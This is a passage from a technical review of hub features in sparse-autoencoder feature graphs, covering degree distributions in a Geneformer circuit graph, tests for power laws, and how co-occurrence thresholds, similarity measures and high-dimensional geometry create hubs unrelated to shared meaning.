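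Every edge in this graph starts at a layer-5 feature, so the degrees are out-degrees. The graph has 1,393,850 edges, with a mean of 343 and a median of 284 per feature. Eight features have no edges, 759 (18.7%) have more than 500, and 72 (1.8%) have more than 1,000. Half of the edges lead to layer 6 and only 18% to layer 17, because the effect of removing one feature fades with distance.

The three downstream layers have 13,824 features in total, so the largest hub changes about 15% of the features it could change, and the average feature changes 2.5%. These numbers also depend on how much one measures. In an earlier study, Kendiukhov used 200 cells and 12 downstream layers to trace 30 well-annotated features, which averaged 1,737 edges each. Most of the difference between the two studies' averages comes from the number of layers, since the average per layer was 145 in the earlier study and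 114 in the later one.

The hub with 2,138 edges is labeled "negative regulation of gene expression". The next largest, with 2,098, is a feature for the point in the cell cycle just before a cell divides. Others in the top 20 have labels for transcription factors, RNA processing, DNA damage and herpes simplex infection. Kendiukhov labeled each feature by taking the 50 genes closest to its direction and checking which gene sets in existing databases they overlapped with. The herpes label presumably reflects shared genes rather than a virus.

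Eight of the top 20 hubs have no label, which is no more than one would expect by chance. Of all the traced features, 46% are unlabeled, so a random 20 would include about nine. Kendiukhov nevertheless emphasizes the unlabeled hubs and concludes that they dominate the graph.

Kendiukhov uses activation frequency only as a 0.1% cut-off and does not compare it with degree. This is a serious gap because removing a feature changes nothing on tokens where it was inactive, so a frequent feature has more opportunities to affect others. The average feature in this SAE fires on 0.7% of tokens, but a feature that passed the cut-off could fire on anything from 0.1% of tokens to all of them. K562 cells also divide constantly, and features for cell division and RNA processing may be active in nearly every cell. The top hubs could have so many edges because they play a special role, because they fire often,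 or both.

### How to read the tail

Hubs are usually shown on a complementary cumulative plot instead of a histogram, because most of a histogram's bins at high degrees contain one feature or none. For each degree $k$ on the horizontal axis, the curve shows the share of features with at least $k$ edges, and both axes are logarithmic. For Geneformer, 50% of features have at least 284 edges, 18.7% have at least 500, and 1.8% have at least 1,000.

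In a power law, the share of nodes with exactly $k$ edges is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. For large $k$, the cumulative share is then

$$\Pr(K\ge k)\propto k^{-(\alpha-1)},$$

which is a straight line with slope $-(\alpha-1)$ on logarithmic axes. Doubling the degree always divides the number of remaining nodes by the same factor, however large the degree already is. That is why such a network is called scale-free.

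Other distributions bend downwards on a log-log plot. An exponential distribution, in which the number of nodes with at least a given degree falls by the same fraction for every extra 100 edges, bends sharply. A lognormal, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve, bends more gently and can look straight over a short range. Both have hubs in a loose sense. People usually call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than an exponential one, so a lognormal is heavy-tailed, but it is not scale-free.

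The Geneformer curve steepens as the number of edges increases. Its average slope is −1.7 between 284 and 500 edges, −3.4 between 500 and 1,000, and −5.2 between 1,000 and 2,000. The last figure is rough because only two features have more than 2,000 edges, but the steepening is already clear below 1,000.

### Testing for a power law

Looking at a plot is not enough, because the eye is quick to find straight lines. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out the standard test in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009). Since real networks rarely follow a power law at low degrees, the test needs a lower cut-off $k_{\min}$. One tries many cut-offs, fits a power law above each, and keeps the one with the smallest gap between the fitted curve and the data. For a given cut-off with $n$ nodes at or above it, the maximum-likelihood exponent is approximately

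$$\hat\alpha = 1+n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{k_i}{k_{\min}-\tfrac12}\right]^{-1}.$$

The maximum-likelihood exponent is the one that makes the observed degrees most probable. It is more reliable than an exponent estimated by fitting a line to the cumulative plot, because neighbouring points on that plot are calculated from mostly the same nodes.

Some exponent will always fit best, even if the data look nothing like a power law. Clauset and colleagues check for this by generating many artificial data sets from the fitted model, fitting each in the same way, and counting how often the artificial data lie further from their fit than the real data do from theirs. They reject the power law if this happens in 10% of cases or fewer. Even if the power law passes this test, another distribution may still fit better. A likelihood ratio shows whether the observed degrees are more probable under the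 power law or under, say, a lognormal, and a significance test shows whether the difference could be due to chance.

Kendiukhov does not fit a power law, but the published list of the top 20 hubs is enough to estimate an exponent with the formula. Using the 20th hub's 1,327 edges as the cut-off gives $\hat\alpha$ of about 6.7, with a standard error of about 1.3. Networks called scale-free usually have exponents between 2 and 3. With an exponent of 2.5, about a third of the nodes above a given degree also exceed twice that degree, compared with about one in fifty at 6.7.

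The other published counts allow a rough comparison of three distributions. The lognormal in the table has the published mean and median. The exponential and the power law each pass through the counts at 500 and 1,000.

| Edges | Features above this | Lognormal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 759 | 725 | 759 | 75​​9 |
| 1,000 | 72 | 82 | 72 | 72 |
| 1,500 | 10 | 14 | 7 | 18 |
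| 2,000 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 7 |

Beyond 1,000 edges, the power law predicts too many large hubs. The lognormal stays close to the measured counts throughout, although it uses no information about the tail. The counts above 1,500 are too small to separate the lognormal from the exponential. A proper test would need all 4,065 degrees, and anyone could run it on the circuit graphs that Kendiukhov has released. The mean is 1.2 times the median and the maximum is about six times the mean, so the distribution is skewed, and for now "heavy-tailed" is much easier to defend than "scale-free".

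Even distributions with far longer tails can fail the test. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) applies it to a library of computer-checked mathematics, in which edges record which results depend on which others. A few entries have tens of thousands of citations, while most have at most one. The fitted in-degree exponent is 1.78 above a cut-off of 20, and the tail covers more than four orders of magnitude, but a truncated power law, which eventually falls faster than a pure one, fits significantly better. For out-degree, every alternative beats the pure power law, even though the maximum of 522 is 27 times the median, compared with only 7.5 times for Geneformer's largest hub. In *Scale-Free Networks Are Rare* (2019), Broido and Clauset tested nearly 1,000 networks and found that a lognormal fitted most of them at least as well as a power law.

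### Language-model graphs

Balcells and colleagues built one of the larger language-model graphs, a correlation graph for GPT-2 Small. At their correlation threshold of 0.95, more than half of the features at each layer have no counterpart in the neighbouring layer, and the share reaches 80% in later layers. The typical feature therefore has degree zero, and features with more than ten neighbours are rare until the threshold falls to about 0.2.

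Using more text would probably not change these results much. When Balcells and colleagues repeated the calculation with 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, the correlations for one pair of layers changed by only 0.00019 on average. However, most correlations are close to zero, so the small average doesn't rule out larger changes in the few that are not, which include a hub's edges.

Other graphs limit degree by construction. Clarke and colleagues cap each connected group at 200 features, so no feature can keep more than 199 edges. The Adaptive Graph SAE allows each feature at most three parents, so no in-degree exceeds three.

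Researchers often remove the features most likely to be hubs before they draw any edges. Winnicki and colleagues dropped punctuation-like features, boilerplate features, and features with very little activity in their biology textbook. They then dropped the least-supported 20% of the remaining features in each layer. Their Jaccard graph therefore lacks the rarest features and most of the generic ones.

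*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler filter. Its graph links features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B when their activations correlate across the tokens of a prompt. Each layer's SAE has 16,384 features. The researchers removed every feature that fires on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, since such features tend to be generic and hard to interpret, and then any feature left without edges. Both steps are sensible for finding groups of features about one concept, but the finished graph cannot show how many edges the frequent features would have had, or how many features had none.

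Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) come closest to claiming a power law for a language model. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, they describe a containment index as approximately linear on logarithmic axes, with a slope of about −0.80, over values from 5 to 80. A lognormal can easily look straight over a range this short.

### How thresholds and filters change the tail

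Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to correlation networks*, call thresholding probably the most widespread way to turn correlations into a network, but say it "suffers from multiple problems". They add that most of their concerns also apply to networks built from co-occurrence. A small example shows how much the threshold can change the apparent size of hubs.

Take 1,000 features and a million tokens, and let the feature at rank $i$ fire on a fraction $0.5/i$ of the tokens. The most frequent feature fires on half of them and the rarest on 0.05%. This is a version of Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies, and according to *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), SAE feature frequencies tend towards it. Suppose the features have nothing to do with one another, and each pair shares exactly as many tokens as chance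 predicts:

$$n_{ij}=1{,}000{,}000\cdot\frac{0.5}{i}\cdot\frac{0.5}{j}=\frac{250{,}000}{ij}.$$

If an edge requires 100 shared tokens, two features are linked when the product of their ranks is at most 2,500. The feature at rank 10 is then linked to every other feature down to rank 250, which gives it 249 edges. The table shows the results for other thresholds and filters.

| Shared tokens needed | Features kept | Mean degree | Median | Maximum | Maximum ÷ mean |
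|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All 1,000 | 116 | 49.5 | 999 | 9 |
| 100 | All 1,000 | 16.4 | 4.5 | 999 | 61 |
| 1,000 | All 1,000 | 1.4 | 0 | 249 | 177 |
| 100 | The 500 that fire on at least 0.1% of tokens | 27.0 | 9.5 | 499 | 18 |
| 100 | The 951 that fire on at most 1% of tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The first three rows use the same activations. Raising the threshold from 10 to 1,000 shared tokens increases the ratio of maximum to mean degree about 20-fold, because typical features lose nearly all their edges while the most frequent feature keeps a quarter. Three-quarters of the features then have no edges. Deleting those features lowers the ratio from 177 to 44, even though no edges change.

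Dropping rare features has a similar effect. They have few edges, so they lower the mean degree, and they make up many of the hubs' neighbours. Without the rarest 500 features, the maximum degree falls from 61 to 18 times the mean. Dropping frequent features instead, with the 1% limit used for the Gemma graph, removes every edge at this threshold.

The ratio of maximum to mean degree can also be low when the distribution has a long tail. In the loosest graph, 25 features are tied at 999 edges because they already connect to every other feature. This limit does not explain Geneformer's modest ratio, since its largest hub connects to only about 15% of the features it could. But Kendiukhov's counts use a single effect-size threshold and exclude the 543 features below the frequency cut-off. Those features would probably have had few edges, so including them would make the hubs stand out somewhat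 more. A stricter threshold might do the same.

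## How frequency and geometry produce hubs without shared meaning

Among the 1,000 unrelated features in the Zipf example, the most frequent one had 999 edges, while half of the features had four or fewer. In any graph with a count threshold, the same arithmetic predicts a feature's degree from its frequency alone. Dividing the counts by frequency changes this bias but rarely removes it. Graphs based on decoder directions can have another kind of hub, which forms even when frequency has no effect.

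### Edges from chance alone

Suppose feature $i$ fires on a fraction $p_i$ of $N$ tokens, independently of all other features. On average it shares $Np_ip_j$ tokens with feature $j$. If an edge requires $t$ shared tokens, feature $i$ can expect an edge to every feature with

$$p_j\ge\frac{t}{N p_i}.$$

The more often feature $i$ fires, the less often another feature has to fire to be linked to it. With a million tokens and a threshold of 50, a line-break feature that fires on 5% of tokens links to every feature that fires on at least 0.1% of them. A volcano feature that fires on 0.05% of tokens links only to features that fire on at least 10%, which is roughly the frequency at which Sun and colleagues start to call a feature dense.

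If both features are paired with a third feature that fires on 0.2% of tokens, the line-break feature will share an average of 100 tokens with it by chance, which is enough for an edge. The volcano feature will share an average of one, which is too few. For an edge, the volcano feature would need to share 50 of its 500 tokens, which is 50 times the number expected by chance. The line-break feature would usually keep its edge even if it and the third feature fired together at only 60% of the chance rate, so an edge can join two features that fire together less often than chance.

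In the TopK SAE where the median feature fires on 0.43% of tokens, this line-break feature would link to more than half of the dictionary by chance. Using more text without raising the threshold adds more chance links. With 100 million tokens and a threshold of 50, the line-break feature links to every feature that fires on at least 0.001% of tokens, and even the volcano feature links to every feature that fires on more than 0.1%.

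The resulting graph also looks organised. Two features that both fire on more than $\sqrt{t/N}$ of tokens (0.71% in the example with a million tokens) always link to each other, and two features below that frequency never do. The frequent features therefore form a core, and the rare ones attach only to the core. Masuda, Miwa and Konno (2004) derive the consequences for graphs of this type in *Analysis of scale-free networks based on a threshold graph with intrinsic vertex weights*. All the neighbours of a rare feature link to one another, so they could be mistaken for a tight community of related concepts. Any two features that have edges are at most two steps apart.

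### Why the tail has a slope of −1

If frequencies follow a power law, the degrees do too, and their exponent is always the same. Let the feature at rank $i$ fire on a fraction $c/i^{s}$ of tokens. Features $i$ and $j$ then link when

$$\frac{Nc^2}{(ij)^s}\ge t,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad ij\le M=\Big(\frac{Nc^2}{t}\Big)^{1/s}.$$

The feature at rank $i$ has about $M/i$ edges, so about $M/k$ features have at least $k$ edges. On logarithmic axes, a plot of this count against $k$ is a straight line with slope −1, up to the point where a feature links to the whole graph. The exponent $s$ affects $M$ but not the slope. In the Zipf example, $M$ is 2,500, and doubling the rank from 10 to 20 cuts the degree from 249 to 124. If frequency fell with the square of the rank instead, $M$ would drop to 50, but doubling the rank would still roughly halve the degree.

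The slope comes from the symmetry of the edge rule. If the feature at rank 10 links to every feature down to rank 250, the feature at rank 250 links to every feature down to rank 10. Swapping rank and degree therefore leaves the curve unchanged, and a falling straight line has this symmetry only if its slope is −1. If the frequencies do not follow a power law, the curve bends, but a smooth curve still has a slope of −1 where rank and degree are equal. For lognormal frequencies, the slope is shallower than −1 at low degrees and steeper at high degrees.

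A cumulative slope of −1 means that the share of features with exactly $k$ edges is proportional to $k^{-2}$. In *Scale-free Networks without Growth or Preferential Attachment* (2002), Caldarelli, Capocci and colleagues found this exponent in a model where each node has a fixed "fitness" and two nodes link when their fitnesses sum to more than a threshold. They wanted an alternative to the usual explanation of scale-free networks, in which a network grows and new nodes tend to attach to well-connected ones. The fitnesses were exponentially distributed, so the power law in the degrees came from the threshold.

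Their model is the feature graph in logarithms. Taking the logarithm of $p_ip_j$ turns the product into a sum, and the logarithm of a power-law quantity has an exponential distribution. For $n$ nodes, a threshold $\theta$ and fitnesses that decay at rate $\lambda$, Masuda, Miwa and Konno write the degree distribution as

$$P(k)=\frac{n\,e^{-\lambda\theta}}{k^2}.$$

The decay rate appears only in the constant. Masuda, Miwa and Konno also simulated 50,000 nodes with normally distributed fitnesses, which correspond to lognormal frequencies. The degree distribution differed little from that of a similar model whose tail does approach $k^{-2}$. In *Vertex Intrinsic Fitness*, Servedio and Caldarelli derive general conditions for power-law degrees in fitness models and call generating such networks "straightforward".

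An exponent of 2 is at the edge of the range that researchers usually associate with scale-free networks, so a count threshold applied to unrelated features could easily produce a graph that someone would call scale-free. Caldarelli and colleagues raise the same worry about protein networks. If an experiment detects only interactions above a certain strength, and the strength depends on properties of the two proteins, a network that is not scale-free could appear to be. They had not checked whether this happens in protein data.

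Another rule in their paper makes the probability of an edge proportional to the product of the two nodes' fitnesses. Degree is then proportional to fitness, so the two distributions have the same exponent. A feature graph behaves this way when one shared token is enough for an edge and the features are so rare that $Np_ip_j$ is far below 1, because $Np_ip_j$ is then roughly the probability of an edge. Degree also tracks frequency in a weighted graph without a threshold, if degree is the sum of the weights on a feature's edges.

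Real frequencies need not follow a power law. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* finds a peak in the distribution of log firing frequency, which gets sharper as the SAE allows more active features at once. A narrow range of frequencies can still produce hubs. With 100 million tokens and a threshold of 200 co-occurrences, a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens links only to features that fire on at least 0.2%, while one that fires on 0.2% links to any feature that fires on at least 0.1%. If all frequencies lie between those two values, a twofold difference in frequency separates features with almost no edges from features linked to all the others.

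Kendiukhov's Geneformer graph has a steeper tail than this model predicts for power-law frequencies. Its edges come from ablation rather than shared tokens, so the steeper tail doesn't rule out an effect of frequency on its hubs.

### What each measure keeps of frequency

Co-occurrence formulas correct for frequency to different degrees. The table gives their values for the line-break and volcano features, each paired with the partner that fires on 0.2% of tokens. The chance value assumes the two features fire independently, and the maximum assumes the rarer feature fires only where the other does.

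| Measure | Line break, chance | Line break, maximum | Volcano, chance | Volcano, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens in a million | 100 | 2,000 | 1 | 500 |
| Containment of the partner | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Overlap coefficient | 0.05 | 1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.0019 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.25 |
| Dice score | 0.0038 | 0.08 | 0.0008 | 0.40 |
| Simple matching | 0.948 | 0.952 | 0.9975 | 0.9985 |
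| Uncentred cosine | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Phi coefficient | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lift | 1 | 20 | 1 | 500 |

To reach the containment threshold of 0.1 used for feature families, the line-break feature must co-occur with the partner at twice its chance rate, while the volcano feature must do so at 200 times its chance rate. The overlap coefficient divides the shared count by the smaller of the two frequencies, so it equals the larger of the two containments and is biased toward always-active features in the same way.

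Jaccard similarity reverses the advantage, because it can't exceed the smaller frequency divided by the larger. This maximum is 0.04 for the line-break feature and its partner, and 0.25 for the volcano feature. The Dice score is $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard similarity, so it ranks pairs in the same order. With the threshold adjusted to match, it gives the same graph.

Simple matching is the share of tokens on which two features agree, including tokens on which neither fires. Rare features agree with each other on almost every token because they almost never fire. The volcano feature and its partner would score 0.9975 even if they never fired together, which is higher than the line-break feature's maximum possible score with that partner. With a threshold of 0.99, the rare features would be the hubs.

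The phi coefficient subtracts the chance value before it rescales:

$$\phi_{ij}=\frac{p_{ij}-p_ip_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of tokens on which both features fire. It is the Pearson correlation for features that are simply on or off. Independent features score zero on average at any frequency, so phi does not reward a feature just for firing often. Like other correlations, it has a lower maximum when the two frequencies differ. For sparse features, that maximum is about the square root of the Jaccard maximum.

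Leaving out the subtraction brings the frequency bias back. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares activations with an uncentred cosine, which divides the average product of two activations by the square root of the product of their average squares. For on-off features that fire independently, this cosine equals $\sqrt{p_ip_j}$, so a threshold of $\tau$ gives unrelated features the same edges as a count threshold of $N\tau^2$, with the same slope of −1. The paper uses the measure to compare SAEs and not to find hubs, so this is not an objection to its results.

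They also derive the cosine between a feature that one SAE keeps whole and a part that another SAE splits from it. If the part accounts for 4% of the whole feature's energy (its average squared activation), the cosine is the square root of 0.04, or 0.2. A broad feature can therefore have a low cosine with each of its parts even though together they cover it perfectly.

Lift and its logarithm, pointwise mutual information, are noisy for rare features. In a million tokens, the volcano feature and its partner would share one token on average by chance. They would share none 37% of the time, which gives a lift of zero and a logarithm of minus infinity, and three or more about 8% of the time, which gives a lift of at least 3. If the dictionary had 10,000 unrelated partners of this frequency, the volcano feature would have about 800 edges at a threshold of 3. The line-break feature would have none,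 because its lift with such partners would nearly always be between 0.8 and 1.2.

### Significance tests

A significance test asks whether a pair shares more tokens than chance can explain. Under independence, the standard deviation of the shared count is about $\sqrt{Np_ip_j}$ for sparse features. If the true lift is $L$, the expected test score is therefore

$$z\approx\frac{L\,Np_ip_j-Np_ip_j}{\sqrt{Np_ip_j}}=(L-1)\sqrt{Np_ip_j}.$$

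Suppose both pairs have a lift of 1.1 in 100 million tokens. The line-break feature and its partner would share 10,000 tokens by chance but share about 11,000, so $z$ is about 10. The volcano feature and its partner would share 100 by chance but share about 110, so $z$ is about 1. Most tests would put an edge between the line-break pair but not the volcano pair, although the association is equally strong in both.

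If all pairs had this slight association, a test would recreate the count-threshold graph. Requiring $z$ to be at least 5 is the same as requiring

$$Np_ip_j\ge\Big(\frac{5}{0.1}\Big)^2=2{,}500.$$

The line-break feature would link to every feature that fires on at least 0.05% of tokens, and the volcano feature would link only to features that fire on at least 5%. With power-law frequencies, the cumulative degree distribution would again have a slope of −1.

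All pairs of features can plausibly share a small lift. Suppose some tokens activate more features than others, and each token multiplies all firing probabilities by a factor with mean 1 and variance $v$. Every pair then has a lift of $1+v$, whatever the features respond to. If half of the tokens have about 32% more active features than average and the other half about 32% fewer, the lift is 1.1. A TopK SAE fixes the number of active features, which rules out this cause, but differences between kinds of text can still make features fire together. Biologists have a similar problem with correlated genes. In their review of correlation networks, Masuda and colleagues note that two genes may vary together because both depend on temperature and the samples come from environments with different temperatures.

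The usual normal approximation also fails for rare pairs. When the expected count is 1, a score of at least 3 requires only four shared tokens. This happens by chance in 1.9% of cases, about 14 times the rate under the normal approximation. Neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent samples, which tends to make scores look more significant than they are.

### How Li and colleagues compared the measures

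Li and colleagues tested five of these measures on an SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features fired in the same block of 256 tokens, counting only activations above 1. They used the scores from each measure to sort the features into lobes, then checked how well the lobes matched the geometry of the decoder directions.

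One check measured how closely the lobes agreed with clusters based on cosine similarity, and the other tested how well a simple classifier could predict a feature's lobe from its direction. Phi did better on both than simple matching, Jaccard, Dice and overlap, although the mathematics and code lobe appeared with all five measures. Phi's result was 954 standard deviations above the result with shuffled cluster labels in the first check, and 74 above the result with random directions in the second.

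That makes phi a sensible default for finding groups of related features. The result is weaker evidence that phi removes the effect of frequency, because neither shuffled labels nor random directions preserve each feature's frequency. Direction and frequency are also related. When Li and colleagues sorted the features of another layer-12 SAE by frequency, the last third were more aligned with the directions in which the model's activations vary most. A measure that grouped features partly by frequency could therefore match the geometry better than chance. The comparison also concerns clusters, and a measure that finds good clusters can still give some features within them too many edges.

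Counting over blocks of 256 tokens strengthens the effect of frequency on raw counts. If firings were independent from token to token, the line-break feature would appear in almost every block, its partner in 40% and the volcano feature in 12%. The partner and the volcano feature would then appear together in about 5% of blocks by chance, compared with one token in a million. Real features tend to fire in bursts, so the true shares would be lower, but a count threshold that suits tokens would still be far too low for blocks.

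### Hubs in high-dimensional space

Hubs in decoder graphs need a different explanation. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, study how often each point in a data set appears on the other points' lists of $k$ nearest neighbours. High-dimensional data often show what they call hubness, where a few points appear on very many lists and most appear on few or none.

In one experiment, researchers drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution, listed the five nearest neighbours of each, and counted how often each point appeared in the lists. They measured the asymmetry of these counts by skewness, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution and positive when a few values are very high. Skewness rose from 0.118 in three dimensions to 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100. The hubs differed from other points only in their position.

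The explanation starts with the distance between two points $x$ and $y$, measured from the centre of the data:

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert y\rVert^2-2\,x\cdot y.$$

In high dimensions, nearly all points are at about the same distance from the centre, and nearly all pairs are at about the same distance from each other. A point slightly closer to the centre has a smaller $\lVert x\rVert^2$, which, other things being equal, lowers its squared distance to every other point by the same amount. Because the competing distances are so similar, this small reduction is often enough to put the point on many nearest-neighbour lists.

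If 10,000 points are normally distributed in very many dimensions and each has a list of its five nearest neighbours, a point at the typical distance from the centre would appear on about 0.3 lists. A point whose squared distance from the centre is two standard deviations below average would appear on about 45.

Radovanović and colleagues also found hubness in real data. Across 50 data sets, its rank correlation was 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with an estimate of how many dimensions the data actually occupy. Real data usually form clusters, and the hubs tended to be near the centres of their own clusters. Such a hub may be a typical member of its cluster, but its high degree isn't separate evidence of that, because random data produce the same pattern.

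### Decoder directions

This explanation has to change for cosine similarity, which ignores length, so being short gives a vector no advantage. If directions are spread evenly, every vector has the same expected number of neighbours, and Radovanović and colleagues found no hubness when they used cosine on normally distributed data. They did find it in a collection of 2,000 film reviews, represented by word counts and compared by cosine, where the skewness was 8.8.

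An uneven spread of directions can produce hubs under cosine similarity. Suppose 10,000 decoder vectors in 1,000 dimensions all lean slightly towards one shared direction, with a cosine of 0.2 to it, and are otherwise random. One feature has a cosine of 0.4 instead. Its expected cosine with the others is 0.08, while that of a typical pair is 0.04. That small difference puts it among the five nearest neighbours of about 175 features, compared with five for the average feature. It may share nothing with those 175 beyond the direction common to all 10,000.

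A fixed threshold does not reliably prevent hubs in decoder graphs, although Radovanović and colleagues state that hubness does not occur in graphs that link all points within a fixed distance. In this example, linking every pair with a cosine of at least 0.14 would give a typical feature about five edges and the strongly leaning feature about 175.

Decoder vectors in real SAEs are unevenly spread. Li and colleagues found that the cloud of decoder vectors for Gemma-2-2B is much wider along some directions than others, particularly in the middle layers, where the vectors are also most clustered. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measured each decoder vector's cosine with its nearest neighbour in SAEs for layer 12 of the same model. The values were well above those for random directions, though few were extremely high. In one SAE with about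 262,000 features, the features with extremely close neighbours were paired with dead features, which had not fired in more than 250 million tokens. A decoder graph can therefore have strong edges to features that have no edges in a graph based on shared tokens.

These measurements make hubs plausible but don't establish them. They show how similar a feature is to its nearest neighbour, but not how many other features have that same neighbour. If the close features came in pairs, each could have a very similar neighbour without there being any hubs. Counting how many nearest-neighbour lists each SAE feature appears on would show whether there are hubs, but none of these studies reports that count.

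The closest evidence comes from other vectors inside language models. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, examined five models, including Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. They compared the vectors each model uses to score possible next tokens, and counted a token as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. All five models had strong hubness under ordinary distance, and four still did when the vectors were scaled to equal length, which ranks neighbours exactly as cosine similarity does.

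The hubs were mostly "junk" tokens, such as control characters and long runs of spaces, and a token's frequency in text did not correlate with how often it was a neighbour. In Pythia, most of the hubs never occurred in the text sample, and the top five all contained long runs of spaces, most with a line break. So even a formatting-related hub's high degree need not come from frequency. (Nielsen and colleagues also found hubs among the tokens that models predict, and how often those tokens are neighbours does correlate with their frequency.) Next-token vectors are not SAE features, but they show that cosine comparisons inside a language model can produce hubs with no apparent connection to their neighbours.

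Hubs based on direction and hubs based on firing can be different features. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features in an SAE with perfect reconstruction can have identical directions but never fire together, or always fire together but have directions at right angles. In practice the two kinds of similarity are related, though Li and colleagues found the relation weaker in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B than in layer 12.

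## Hubs of punctuation, line breaks and format tokens

No study of a language model seems to have published a ranked list of its most connected SAE features and what each one responds to. The only such list appears to be in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, but that study's model takes genes as input, so its hubs concern gene regulation and cell division. The evidence that a language model's mega-hubs are punctuation features is therefore indirect. Some of it concerns SAE features, and some concerns the tokens themselves, which can behave differently from the features.

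### Feature graphs and feature maps

Winnicki and colleagues come closest to saying directly that punctuation and format features are hubs. They report that many highly active features in their SAEs reflect punctuation, formatting or broad patterns of discourse, even when the text is a single biology textbook. They argue that a graph including all these features would describe generic model behaviour as much as biology. But they filtered the features before drawing any edges, so they give no degrees for the ones they dropped.

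A second hint is that Clarke and colleagues had to ignore special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, to get a usable graph for Gemma-2-2B.

SAEs contain many punctuation features. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) used a language model to label 36,864 SAE features from SmolLM2, a small open model, based on the 16 passages that most activated each feature. They then mapped the features so that those with similar labels lie close together. One region contains a feature for sentence endings such as full stops and ellipses, another for a wider range of sentence boundaries, and others for dashes and list markers. A crowded region shows that many features have similar labels, not that they fire together, so it isn't evidence of hubs.

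Some labels also look like artefacts of the labelling prompt, which put double angle brackets around each activating token. Several labels describe the brackets as if they were part of the original text. Feature 9529, for example, is labelled as responding to short command words "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". A few of the map's format features may therefore be ordinary word features.

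Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, also find a punctuation-heavy family of features, in GPT-2 Small. They represent each feature as a separate graph. The nodes are the 30 tokens that occur most often near the feature's strong activations, and an edge joins two tokens that occur together there at least three times. A high-degree node in such a graph is therefore a token, not a hub feature. The researchers built 2,048 of these graphs, measured how similar they were, and sorted the features into ten clusters.

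To check the clusters, they classified each feature by whether its tokens were mostly symbols, letters, digits or a mixture, then calculated the share of features that matched the majority in their cluster. The share was 76.0% for the graph method, 75.4% for clusters based on decoder directions and 85.4% for clusters based on simple token counts. Letters were not the majority in any of the decoder clusters. If symbols were the majority in all ten, 75.4% is the proportion of symbol features in the sample, and sorting the features at random would score about the same. In that case, the graph method barely beats chance overall, although it found some clusters of letter-based features that the decoder method missed.

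The high proportion of symbol features is probably due in large part to the text. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues generated about 79,000 tokens from templates that included Python, JavaScript, web addresses and JSON, a data format full of brackets and quotation marks. In such text, almost any feature will activate near punctuation.

### The most frequent features

Under a count threshold, a feature's degree follows how often it fires, so the features that fire most often are the best available guess at the hubs of an unfiltered graph. Sun and colleagues listed such features for Gemma 2 2B. They took the dense features in every layer (those active on more than 10% of tokens) and used automated tests to sort them into six classes.

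| Class | What the features track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | Whatever a passage is currently about | When steering changes which concept a continuation matches, it is the intended one more than 75% of the time |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | More than 20% of the encoder weight lies in the ten weakest output directions |
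| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts firing with a score (AUC) above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine above 0.75 with that direction |

There is no class for commas or brackets. No single punctuation mark makes up 10% of tokens in ordinary English prose, so a feature that fires only on commas can't be dense. The list covers layout through its position features. In layers before the tenth, some features track how far the current token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, and fire regardless of which word is there.

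Sun and colleagues found these features by measuring the distance from the last full stop or line break, but that distance is only a proxy for what the features track. When they inserted extra line breaks into a text, a paragraph feature in layer 5 still tracked the real paragraphs. A researcher who found such a feature at the centre of a graph and labelled it "line break" after looking at a few examples would be wrong.

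The context-binding features, mostly in the middle layers, seem to change meaning from text to text. One pair in layer 12 separates facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one feature of the pair or the other, and a language model judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled. The judge was unsure in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text and in 71% when they came from other texts. Such a feature would have neighbours from every subject, and no single label would fit it. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model uses these features to track the active topic, though they can't rule out a fixed meaning too abstract to put into words.

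Dense features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so one probably fires when some quantity is high and the other when it is low. Both could be hubs in a co-occurrence graph but have few or no edges between them.

Two experiments address whether dense features are real. In one, Sun and colleagues removed the directions used by a layer-25 SAE's dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparser features had no such effect, so the density seems to come from the model's activations rather than an accident of training. In the other, they removed the direction of a nullspace pair while the model ran. The model's predictions became less spread out, and this effect shrank a lot when they froze the model's normalisation step, which suggests that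 the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence.

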